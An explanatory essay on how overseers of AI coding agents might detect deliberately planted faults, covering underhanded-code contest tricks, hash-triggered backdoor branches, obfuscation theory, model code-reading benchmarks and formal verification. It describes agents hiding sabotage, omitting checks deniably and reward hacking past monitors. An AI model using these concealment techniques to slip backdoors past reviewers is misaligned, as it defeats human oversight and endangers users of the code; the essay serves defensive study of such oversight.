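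A ban on unreadable code therefore addresses only obfuscation. An overseer can require descriptive names, short functions and a standard layout, and can reject code that breaks these rules. The rules are worthwhile because it would be foolish to run a program that nobody can follow. But underhanded code can satisfy all of them, and a clean style may even make a reader less suspicious.

The ban still makes sabotage harder. Obfuscating a program is mechanical, but an underhanded author has to find a fault that looks natural, stays inactive in ordinary use and does something useful when triggered, and even programmers who compete at this often fail.

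### A dishonest warhead detector

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write a simple C program that is as readable and trustworthy-looking as possible but secretly does something malicious. Past challenges have included miscounting votes and skimming money from financial transactions. Shorter and more readable programs earn more points, as do faults that could pass for honest mistakes.

In the scenario for the 2015 contest, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors need to know that each warhead is genuine. They can measure its gamma-ray spectrum, which is a count of the rays detected in each range of energy. Plutonium produces peaks at particular energies that other materials can't easily imitate. But the spectrum would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a program that compares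 it with the spectrum of a genuine warhead and outputs only "yes" or "no".

Contestants had to write the part that makes the comparison. It had to reject ordinary mismatches reliably but accept a fake under special conditions that the host country could arrange. Scott Craver, who runs the contest, received more than 40 entries and describes the best of them in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016).

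Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won with an entry of 66 lines in three files. It checks that the object emits enough radiation, smooths both spectra to bring out their peaks, and then uses a standard formula to measure how similar they are.

The trick relies on the two sizes that C usually uses to store a number with a fractional part, 8 bytes and 4 bytes. Åkesson's code gives its numbers the type `float_t`, whose size depends on which definition a file loads. The file that prepares the spectra loads Åkesson's own definition, which makes each number 8 bytes long. The file that measures similarity loads the system's standard definition, which usually makes each number 4 bytes long. Since neither file loads both definitions, the compiler (the software that turns the source into a runnable program) does not detect the mismatch.

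Each file looks correct by itself, but the second treats every 8-byte number it receives from the first as two 4-byte numbers. Suppose a spectrum had only four values, 10, 1,000, 50 and 20, and ignore the smoothing. The second file expects four numbers, so it reads four 4-byte pieces of memory and stops before reaching the 50 and the 20. Those pieces contain the 10 and the 1,000, which it misreads as about 2.6 and 4.5, along with two zeros.

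So the program ignores half of the spectrum, and in the other half a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The extra zeros don't affect the match because they appear in the same places in both spectra. As Åkesson explains, the comparison then depends on where the peaks are and hardly at all on how high they are. A country could remove most of the plutonium and add another material that emits enough radiation to pass the first check but whose peaks fall in the half that the program ignores.

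To test the idea, Åkesson generated 1,000 artificial materials and, for each, a fake containing only 10% of it. Many of these crude fakes failed, but a dishonest country could choose the best one. One spectrum he shows would pass if the inspectors set the similarity threshold at 0.72 or lower, where 1 is a perfect match.

Craver found nothing else in the code to alert a reader who missed the confusion about `float_t`. The mistake is the absence of a line that should have loaded Åkesson's definition into the second file, so a reviewer reading line by line finds no incorrect line. The reviewer also needs to know the contents of a system file that Åkesson did not write. On one older type of computer, that file gives `float_t` a third size, and the trick fails even though the source is the same.

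### Entries that drew attention

About a third of the entries relied on a value called "not a number", which a computer produces when, for example, it divides zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is smaller than a number comes out false. A program that answers "no" only when the similarity is smaller than some threshold will therefore answer "yes" when the similarity is "not a number".

Most of these entries did not reach the shortlist. The trick needs a division without a check for zero, which a reviewer would notice because experienced C programmers are wary of any such division. Michael Dunphy included a check that looks thorough, but he left out one character, and the check's result never reaches the code that should act on it.

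Ghislain Lemaur hid a fault in the program's logging code. Under certain conditions, a message overruns its space by two bytes and changes an exponent from exactly 2 to slightly more. This breaks the comparison, but the log still shows the exponent as the expected 2.0.

Gregory Stewart's entry works normally at first and becomes unreliable only after repeated comparisons. Part of the deception is that several functions end with the same few lines, except that one has a bracket in a different place. A reader who has learned the pattern is likely to skim past the difference. Craver still thought the entry somewhat suspicious, because it copies the data into an elaborate structure for a job that needs only a simple loop.

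The judges knew that every entry contained a trick and had the entrants' explanations in separate files. They did not measure how often a careful reviewer would miss the trick, so the contest shows only that a skilled person can write very convincing underhanded code. Attackers have also tried this in practice, and Wheeler mentions an attempt to subvert Linux in 2003.

### Small programs, simple languages and strict rules

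Many of the contest's tricks work because C lets a program treat the same memory as different kinds of data. Ordinary Python code cannot confuse 8-byte and 4-byte numbers in this way. Even in C, Åkesson's trick would have failed under a simple rule that every file must include the header declaring its own functions. The two definitions of `float_t` would then have conflicted, and the compiler would have reported an error.

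An overseer can impose such rules more easily on an agent than on a team of programmers, who may have old code and strong preferences. The overseer can specify the language, function length and permitted outside libraries, and use software to reject any code that doesn't comply. Each rule completely removes a class of tricks, even when the reviewer is tired.

Pvote already met most of these demands. It was small and written in Python, and Yee had made it as secure and as easy to verify as he could. It was not designed to conceal anything, yet Yee and Wagner were later able to add a bug that they expected to survive election testing. Wagner considered the bug a fair challenge for readers who knew which 100 lines to examine.

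A simple language rules out confusion about how a computer stores a number, but it can't prevent an author from clearly writing the wrong instruction. If a program counts a vote one screen before the voter confirms it, every line may still be valid and easy to read. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know what the program should do at each point and compare that with what it does. Pvote's assurance document was useful for this comparison, which is much easier for 100 lines than for 30,000.

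Small size helps only if the whole task is small. Splitting a large program into short files makes each file easier to read but creates more places where two files have to be consistent. Åkesson hid his trick in one of those places, in a program of 66 lines. A reviewer of a program split into files should check what passes between them, including the type and range of each value, as well as the files themselves.

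### Planted faults that look like mistakes

The contest's organisers reward deniability: the author should be able to plausibly call the fault an innocent error when someone finds it. Josh Lospinoso's entry calls `sinf`, which calculates a sine, where it should call `isinf`, which checks whether a number is infinite. Åkesson explains his own trick under the heading "The mistake", where he writes that one file "fails to include the header file". Programmers make both kinds of error by accident.

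A reviewer may therefore learn very little from a single fault about whether to trust the author's other work, because accidental faults are so common. Suppose 21 programs contain a certain flaw, 20 by accident and one because its author planted it. A reviewer who finds all 21 flaws has found the sabotage, but the chance that a given one was deliberate is less than 5%.

Coding assistants are another source of accidental faults. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional software engineers, reports that assistants write plausible code with incomplete security unless told otherwise. It also cites an earlier experiment in which developers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Carelessness is the ordinary explanation when a model leaves out a security check, so a deliberate omission would be easier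 to pass off as an accident.

The agent's reasoning could settle the question if it contained the plan, and OpenAI's monitor often detected such plans in cases of reward hacking. But an agent may not need to write out a plan to make a short omission.

Evidence of intent is more likely to come from many programs than from one. Accidental faults should be scattered, and most would help nobody in particular. If an agent's mistakes repeatedly weaken the same kind of check, or give access to the same outsider, chance is a poor explanation. Investigators can also give an agent the same task a thousand times, which they cannot do with a human suspect. They could then change one detail, such as whether the program will guard anything valuable, and see whether the fault becomes more common.

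## Language models as readers of ordinary and obfuscated code

Finding a pattern in an agent's mistakes requires reading many of its programs. Agents already write more code than people have time to review, so the reader will often be another language model. That model may not be reliable enough. In OpenAI's reward-hacking experiment, GPT-4o missed 40% of the hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and code.

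Researchers often test how well a model understands code by asking it what a program will output. They can check the answer by running the program, so nobody has to judge it.

### Predicting a program's output

An early benchmark of this kind, now mainly a historical baseline, comes from Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. The model reads the function and the input and must state exactly what the function returns. A second task gives the output and asks for any input that would produce it. The functions avoid difficult arithmetic, and a good programmer should be able to work each one out in a minute or so without taking notes. This is one of them:

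```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The command `rstrip("a")` removes every "a" from the end of a text, stopping at the first other character. The function's first line runs this command, which removes nothing from the input "xxxxaaee" because the text ends in "e". The second line removes both e's, so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the two lines ran in the opposite order. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 81% when it reasoned in writing first.

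Meta tried to improve this skill by training the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, on execution traces (*CWM*, 2025). Meta ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables as each line ran. The model learned from these records to write its own traces, alternating between the next line to run and the values the variables then hold. *Debugging code world models* (2026) compares such a model to a simulator of the program.

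The Code World Model predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval's outputs when it answered immediately, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens and the trace 497, both long for functions of at most 13 lines.

Meta also trained smaller models with and without the traces. Training on the traces raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but hardly changed the share of real software bugs the model could fix (18.6% without traces, 18.4% with them). How well a model does on programming tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can follow someone else's program.

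### Longer runs

CRUXEval's functions finish almost at once. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer runs. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. In each case, a model predicted the program's final output for two inputs, one giving a short run and the other a longer one. For the longer run, it also predicted the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after the loop ended. The models could reason but could not run code.

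| Model and reasoning setting | Short run (%) | Long run (%) | Values inside the loop (%) | Values after the loop (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

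The last two columns matter most for oversight because they cover values that a program normally discards without anyone seeing them. Even the best model got more than a third of these values wrong. On a routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other model answered any correctly.

The length of the run may not explain the whole decline. A longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce larger numbers, and the questions about variables require a different answer format. In 2,397 comparisons on identical Python source, switching to the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones.

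These errors are hard to predict from how the source code looks. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between errors and cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many paths the source contains, although *CodeSense* (2025), a benchmark of real Python, C and Java code, cites earlier findings that models do worse as programs become more complex. An overseer should not assume that a model has understood a program just because the program is simple.

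### Five passes and five million

There are two ways to find a program's result without running it: work through the steps, or find a shortcut that makes them unnecessary. A model that has to work through the steps is limited by how much it can write. This loop has no obvious shortcut:

```python
x = 3
for i in range(5):
    x = (x * x + i) % 1000003
print(x)
```

Each pass squares `x`, adds the pass number (counting from 0) and keeps the remainder after division by 1,000,003. The successive values of `x` are 9, 82, 6,726, 238,944 and 63,858, and the program prints the last. A model can easily write out these five steps.

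If the 5 becomes 5,000,000, Python still runs the loop in about a second. But the Code World Model's traces of CRUXEval functions use about 23 tokens per executed line, and this loop executes two lines per pass. At that rate the trace would need about 230 million tokens, and the model's context window holds 131,000. Even a list of the values of `x` alone would need more than 5 million. The model could compute a few passes in its layers between one token and the next, but far too few to make the list fit.

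Accuracy is another obstacle, because one wrong value normally makes all the later ones wrong. The model could make no more than about one error in 7 million passes to have an even chance of reaching the right answer. On CRUXEval, about 3% of the Code World Model's predicted states were wrong.

Sometimes a shortcut does exist. One program in Chen and colleagues' benchmark reads a string of zeros and ones and counts the stretches that meet a certain condition. The short run uses five characters and the long run 1,002, but the long string just repeats "01". For m repetitions the count is m(m + 1), so 501 repetitions give 501 × 502 = 251,502, the correct output. Even if the repeating string had 5 million characters, the formula would take only one multiplication. It would not apply if the zeros and ones came in an irregular order.

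Correct answers do not show whether a model used such a formula or worked through the steps. In a small pilot, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true statement about how each of 12 difficult programs behaves, which might have helped it skip steps. It got 26 of 36 answers right with these statements and 24 without them. When it had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right either way. A model can know a useful fact about a loop without being able to use it, though the pilot is too small to rule out a benefit from the statements.

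### The same behaviour with a different appearance

The programs in these tests were not written to mislead anyone. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of Python programs without changing what they compute. They used the 800 functions from CRUXEval and 479 questions based on human solutions to programming problems, and tested 17 models, all since replaced by newer ones. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on the changed programs, in percentage points, when the models answered without written reasoning.

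| Change | CRUXEval functions | Human solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral names such as `Var_1` | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Added code that has no effect | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False messages in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

A false comment harmed performance about as much as all three structural changes together, although the interpreter ignores comments. Three models trained to reason at length were more robust under most of the changes, but they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. One of them, QwQ-32B, sometimes wrote more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens. Misleading text can therefore lengthen a review even if the reviewer reaches the right answer.

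An overseer can have software delete the comments before a model reads the code. Names are harder to deal with, because replacing them with neutral ones makes models less accurate at predicting the code's output. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 37 Python classes (bundles of related functions) and 96 Python contest solutions. Averaged over the models, neutral names lowered accuracy by about 4 points on the classes and 7 on the contest solutions. Misleading names lowered it by 4 and 3 points. The most harmful names, long strings of characters that look alike, lowered it by 9 and 14 points, but a reviewer would notice them at once and could replace them.

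Part of the loss may come from weaker recall of memorized answers. When the researchers changed the inputs to the contest solutions, GPT-4o sometimes gave the output for the old input. It did this in 13 cases with the original names but only 2 with misleading ones, which suggests that familiar names had helped it recall an answer.

Neutral names did more harm when the model had to explain what a program was for. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper, but after the researchers renamed everything in it, the model described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its average score for summarising classes, as graded by another run of GPT-4o, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. An overseer who removes names to avoid being misled by them therefore also loses much of the evidence about the program's purpose.

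*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, on ten Python and ten JavaScript functions. The obfuscations included misleading names and control-flow flattening, a standard method that cuts a program into pieces and adds code to choose which piece runs next, so the layout no longer shows the order in which they run. Five models got less than 16% of the original functions right, too little to reveal much about the effect of obfuscation. The best model fell from 63.8% to 57.0% with flattening and to 51.8% with misleading names. The next best fell from 45.0% to 37.6% and 34.2%, respectively. Fifty computer science students who did the same tasks in an earlier study lost about 6 points to flattening, a drop similar to those of the two best models.

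*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found that obfuscation also lowered accuracy on 3,300 output-prediction cases in Java. All these results come from benign programs with altered surface features, and most of the models tested were small or out of date. Current models probably lose less accuracy, but they are not immune. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it rebuilt readable code from an obfuscated version. If one model cleans up code for another to review, the second may receive readable code that still contains the false names.

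### Searching for planted backdoors

Predicting outputs is only a stand-in for a reviewer's usual task of noticing that something is wrong. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted backdoors in open-source network software, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses. They gave AI agents only the binaries, the compiled files of machine instructions that a computer runs. Compiling had removed most of the names and the original structure, but the agents could use tools that translate machine instructions back into rough source code. In most tasks, the agents had to identify the function that contained the backdoor.

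The best model in that report, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. A skilled human analyst could have spotted any of the backdoors fairly easily. On clean binaries, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28% of the time.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. A version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% and raised no false alarms, a much better balance, although a benchmark with 33 tasks can include only a few clean binaries. Newer models probably do better.

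False alarms matter so much because most programs have no backdoor. If one program in a thousand has one, a review of 1,000 programs at Gemini's detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 170 false alarms and have an even chance of finding the real backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

Source code should be easier to read than a binary, but false alarms remain a problem. Amazon Web Services has released a benchmark of 14,822 code samples in 16 languages to test whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky.

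The agents succeeded with some of the planted backdoors and failed with others. Claude Opus 4.5 found the one in the web server within five minutes. It listed the outside functions that the software relied on and noticed one that runs operating-system commands. It then traced this function to code that ran any command an outsider placed in a certain part of a web request.

In the address-assigning program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command. But the program also runs legitimate commands, and the model assumed this was one of them. It never checked the command's source, a message that anyone on the network could send.

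The model failed because it accepted an innocent explanation too early. It could have traced the command to its source without predicting any output, so long computation played no part.

### When a reviewer needs only a property

A reviewer may be able to judge whether a program is safe without knowing its output. A reader can see that the loop above opens no network connection, stops after 5 million passes and prints one whole number smaller than 1,000,003, whatever values `x` takes. This is a good reply to the argument about long computations, and such properties cover much of what an overseer wants to know.

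Reading code works best for ruling out actions that the program has no means of taking. A program cannot open a connection or delete a file without an instruction to do so, however long it runs. The reader still has to check any libraries the program uses and reject code that assembles new instructions while it runs.

If the instruction does exist, the reader can often tell only that the program might carry it out, as with the repeated-squaring program that might delete a folder. An overseer can act as if the program will do so and refuse permission, which is sensible when the task doesn't require deleting anything.

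Tracing where data come from and where they go usually doesn't require knowing their exact values either. But the reader has to follow each piece of data through every function that handles it, which takes patience, as the overlooked backdoor shows.

Whether a program ever stops is harder to predict. No method can determine this for every program, but many ordinary loops have an obvious end. Meta tested the Code World Model on 230 small Python programs, half of which could run forever. The model judged about 94% correctly with extended reasoning but only 37% when it answered immediately, which is worse than always answering that the program stops. Meta warns that large real programs are harder and contain hundreds or thousands of loops that stop for every one that does not.

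The model did much worse at predicting how fast a program's running time and memory use grow with input size. Under a scoring rule that required correct answers for every variant of a problem, it succeeded on 41.3% of problems for running time and 12.3% for memory.

The reply fails when the property to be checked is whether the result is correct, such as whether a program has picked the best of a million plans or added up a budget correctly. It is also of limited use when an honest program needs the same powers as a dishonest one. For example, an agent that checks travel expenses has to query a database and send its findings somewhere. The reviewer can confirm from the source that the program does both, but still has to decide whether it uses the right records and recipient, which depends on what the program is supposed to do.

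## What theory says about understanding a program from its text

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem, and it goes back to a paper Alan Turing wrote in 1936. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose someone had written a function `halts` that reads any program and always returns the right answer. They could then write this:

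```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True: pass
```

If `halts` returns "yes" for this program, the program runs forever. If `halts` returns "no", the program stops at once. The answer is wrong either way, so no such function can exist.

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of behaviour. A property concerns behaviour if programs that behave alike either all have it or all lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Deletes a folder on some input" is an example. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose a checker could always decide the property. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and makes the answer wrong. If the checker returns "yes", the program imitates one that lacks the property, and if it returns "no", the program imitates one that has it.

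### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem is about checkers that must judge every program, which an overseer doesn't have to do. The proof shows only that each checker must fail on some program, such as one written to contradict it. A checker can avoid wrong answers by sometimes returning "don't know", and the overseer can reject every program that gets this result, although some harmless programs will then be rejected too.

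An overseer can also restrict what the agent may write. Every program stops if the language fixes the number of passes through each loop before the loop starts and doesn't let functions call themselves. Properties of the text, such as whether it contains a particular command, are also easy to decide.

The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. An overseer can learn whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. In principle, even the halting problem is solvable when memory is finite, because a program that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this doesn't help in practice.

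Even a simple, natural program can be a hard case. One short program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it's even or triples it and adds one if it's odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program stops for every starting number, but mathematicians have worked on it for decades without proving or disproving it.

### Hiding everything except behaviour

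An author may also make a program hard to understand on purpose. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked how far this can go in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001). An ideally obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that a reader could efficiently work out nothing from its text that they couldn't also work out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. If every program could be obfuscated this well, an overseer would learn nothing from reading source code that they couldn't learn from testing.

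Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their counterexample starts with two secret random strings, `a` and `b`, and combines two tasks in one program:

```python
def f(mode, x):
    if mode == 0: return b if x == a else 0
    if mode == 1: return 1 if run(x, a) == b else 0
```

In mode 0, the function returns `b` if the input is `a`, and 0 otherwise. In mode 1, the input is a program. The function runs that program on `a` and returns 1 if the result is `b`.

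If `a` has 128 bits, each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, so they can't distinguish `f` from a similar program whose mode 0 always returns 0.

Someone who has the text can tell the two programs apart, however scrambled the text is. They take the scrambled program, fix it in mode 0, and feed it to the same program in mode 1. The result is 1 for `f` and almost certainly 0 for the other program. The text reveals something that inputs and outputs do not, because other programs can run the text.

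This result is less encouraging for reviewers than it sounds, because the counterexample is artificial, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, and the proof does not show that a reader can uncover any particular secret in an ordinary program. They also point out that their result does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation, and they propose some definitions.

A weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, ensures that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another might calculate n(n + 1)/2. If the shorter one is padded to the same length, a reader of the obfuscated version cannot find out which method the author used. The definition does not guarantee that any specific fact will be hidden, and if every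 program with a certain behaviour reveals a secret, the obfuscated one will too.

For years, nobody knew whether such an obfuscator could exist under assumptions that cryptographers trusted. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to construct one. The construction is secure if several problems are hard even for very powerful attackers. One of these problems, solving large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors, is also the basis of much recent encryption. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, but cryptographers have studied them closely.

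The construction is efficient only in the theoretical sense that the computation it requires grows polynomially with the size of the program. In practice, the overhead is far too high for ordinary software. An agent today could not obfuscate its code this way unnoticed, because the result would be an enormous, unreadable program that nobody could mistake for normal code.

### A branch with a secret trigger

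Hiding a trigger takes much less machinery. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length. Computing the hash is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to go back from the hash to a text that produces it. Suppose an agent writes a program to check expense claims and includes these lines:

```python
h = sha256(note.encode()).hexdigest()
if h == "2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824":
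    approve(claim)
```

The program approves any claim whose note hashes to the stored value. A reviewer can see this branch and what it does, but the source doesn't contain the note that activates it.

The note here is "hello", which a reviewer could find in moments by trying common words. A date would also be easy to find, since a century has fewer than 37,000 of them. If the note were 20 random letters, trying every possibility at a trillion guesses a second would take more than 600 million years, so ordinary tests would have practically no chance of activating the branch.

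The reviewer also can't tell whether anyone knows the trigger. The author may have hashed a secret note, or may have typed in 64 random characters without knowing any input whose hash would match them.

The reviewer can still tell that the branch can only approve a claim, not send data anywhere, and that deleting it would change nothing for honest users. If the program is already in use, the overseer can record every note that activates the branch, and the first such note would reveal the secret. An author can hide what the branch does by encrypting its instructions with a key derived from the trigger, but the program then contains unreadable data and a command to run it, which is more suspicious than the original branch.

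The pattern has legitimate uses. Login software stores hashes of passwords so that thieves who copy the database don't get the passwords. An expense checker has no such need, so it is reasonable to refuse to run one that contains the pattern, and the agent loses little by rewriting it without the branch.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a situation that should be easier for the defender, who has the full text of a function and also the input that may be its trigger. The functions answer yes or no, and the game has four steps:

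1. The attacker chooses an honest function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest one on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

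A random guess is correct half the time. The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who chose both functions after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chance of losing depends on how varied the class of possible functions is. The VC dimension measures this variety as the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Up to a constant factor, the defender's chance of losing is the VC dimension multiplied by ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance is on the order of one in a thousand.

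The defender can win without understanding the function. The defender runs it on a small random sample of inputs, which probably misses the altered ones, and uses the outputs to predict the output on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the function's actual output, the suspect input is probably a trigger.

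This can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the functions from examples. They also show that defence is faster than any learning method for decision trees, in which a path of yes-or-no questions about the input leads to an answer. If inputs are uniformly random and a tree has 1,000 endpoints, the chance that an input reaches one after 40 or more questions is less than one in a billion. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must follow such a long path in either the honest tree or the altered one. The trigger rarely follows a long path in the honest tree, so the defender can detect the backdoor by counting the questions on the path an input takes.

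No fast defence works for circuits of moderate size, which can represent nearly any practical calculation, if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (a basic cryptographic tool) exist. In the proof, the attacker obfuscates an honest function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes from the key the information needed to compute the answer for the trigger, inserts the opposite answer, and obfuscates the result. No fast defender can tell the two versions apart noticeably better than by guessing, even with the whole program and the trigger.

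This is a serious limit on detecting backdoors from program text, but an overseer of coding agents can refuse obfuscated code whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender in the game must accept the honest function, which is also obfuscated in the proof. Christiano and colleagues also note that anyone with the original key could easily detect the backdoor, so it helps to know how a program was made. In other ways, an overseer is worse off than the defender. A real attacker can choose the trigger, and a reviewer who reads code before it runs has no suspect input to examine. The paper cites earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how to plant backdoors in machine-learning models so that nobody can efficiently detect them without such an input.

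The plain hash branch would lose this game, because the defender could simply hash the suspect input and compare. But a backdoor can be less conspicuous than a separate branch without using any cryptography. Christiano and colleagues give an example found by Thomas Read, which looks like this with four inputs that are each true or false:

```python
honest = x4 and x3
altered = ((x1 or x4 and x2) and x2 or x4 and x3) and x3
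```

These give different answers only when `x1`, `x2` and `x3` are true and `x4` is false, which is one case in 16. With 40 inputs, the same pattern would differ in one case out of about a trillion. Yet on random inputs, every operation in the longer formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for a dormant piece of code would find none. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the extra case, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

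### Demanding a proof

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the program's author to supply a proof that the program is safe. Finding out whether a program is safe may be impossible, but checking a proof is mechanical, because each step either follows from the rules or doesn't. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can use this method to check a program from an untrusted source.

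The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which defines what programs may do and what they may assume when they start. The author writes the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver derives a logical statement from the program's actual instructions that, if true, guarantees safety, and checks that the proof establishes it. After that, the program can run as often as needed without further safety checks.

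The receiver has to trust the policy and the software that checks proofs, but doesn't need to trust the author or understand the program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check normally fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. Rice's theorem still applies, but the difficulty falls on the author, because the receiver rejects even a safe program if it comes without a proof.

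A proof covers every input, so it can rule out hidden triggers that tests would miss. Suppose the expense checker must never approve a claim above the limit. To prove this with the hash branch in place, the agent would have to prove that no note for such a claim has the stored hash, which is false if a trigger exists.

Necula's main example is a short function that adds up the integers in a list. Its proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns an integer, but not that the integer is the sum.

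### Models that write verified code

Proving that a program gives the right answer requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output. Languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean let programmers write programs, specifications and proofs together. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of the proof, while Lean users usually have to write out more of it themselves.

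Proofs used to take so much expert labour that few programs had them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write them. It gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof, usually allowing five attempts. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested newer models on a harder task, writing and verifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

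| Language | Solved by any of nine models, 2025 | Best single model, 2025 | Classical algorithms, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% | 7.8% |

Most of the 2025 tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, far less than typical software. But progress has been fast. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only their proofs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a little over a year.

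A larger example is zlib, a widely used data compression program. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and so has an interest in the result. The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). Slides from Lean (2026) show a later version that lets the user set the size limit.

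The same approach can find existing faults. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system of agents that wrote specifications and proofs for three existing software projects. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

An overseer can trust a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. Several people have written independent versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a mistake in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with the others.

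### Proving the wrong thing

De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true of a proof checked against a good specification, but a specification can require too little. The zlib theorem would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, so it doesn't show that the program compresses anything. It also doesn't cover files made by other software. The project relied on zlib's existing tests to check such things.

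Here is a much worse specification, for a Dafny program that should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the guarantee. The program always returns 0, which is wrong for a list such as 5, 3 and 7, but Dafny accepts it because 0 is not negative. A good specification would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Both parts are necessary because the first alone would allow any number in the list, and the second alone would allow a million for the list above.

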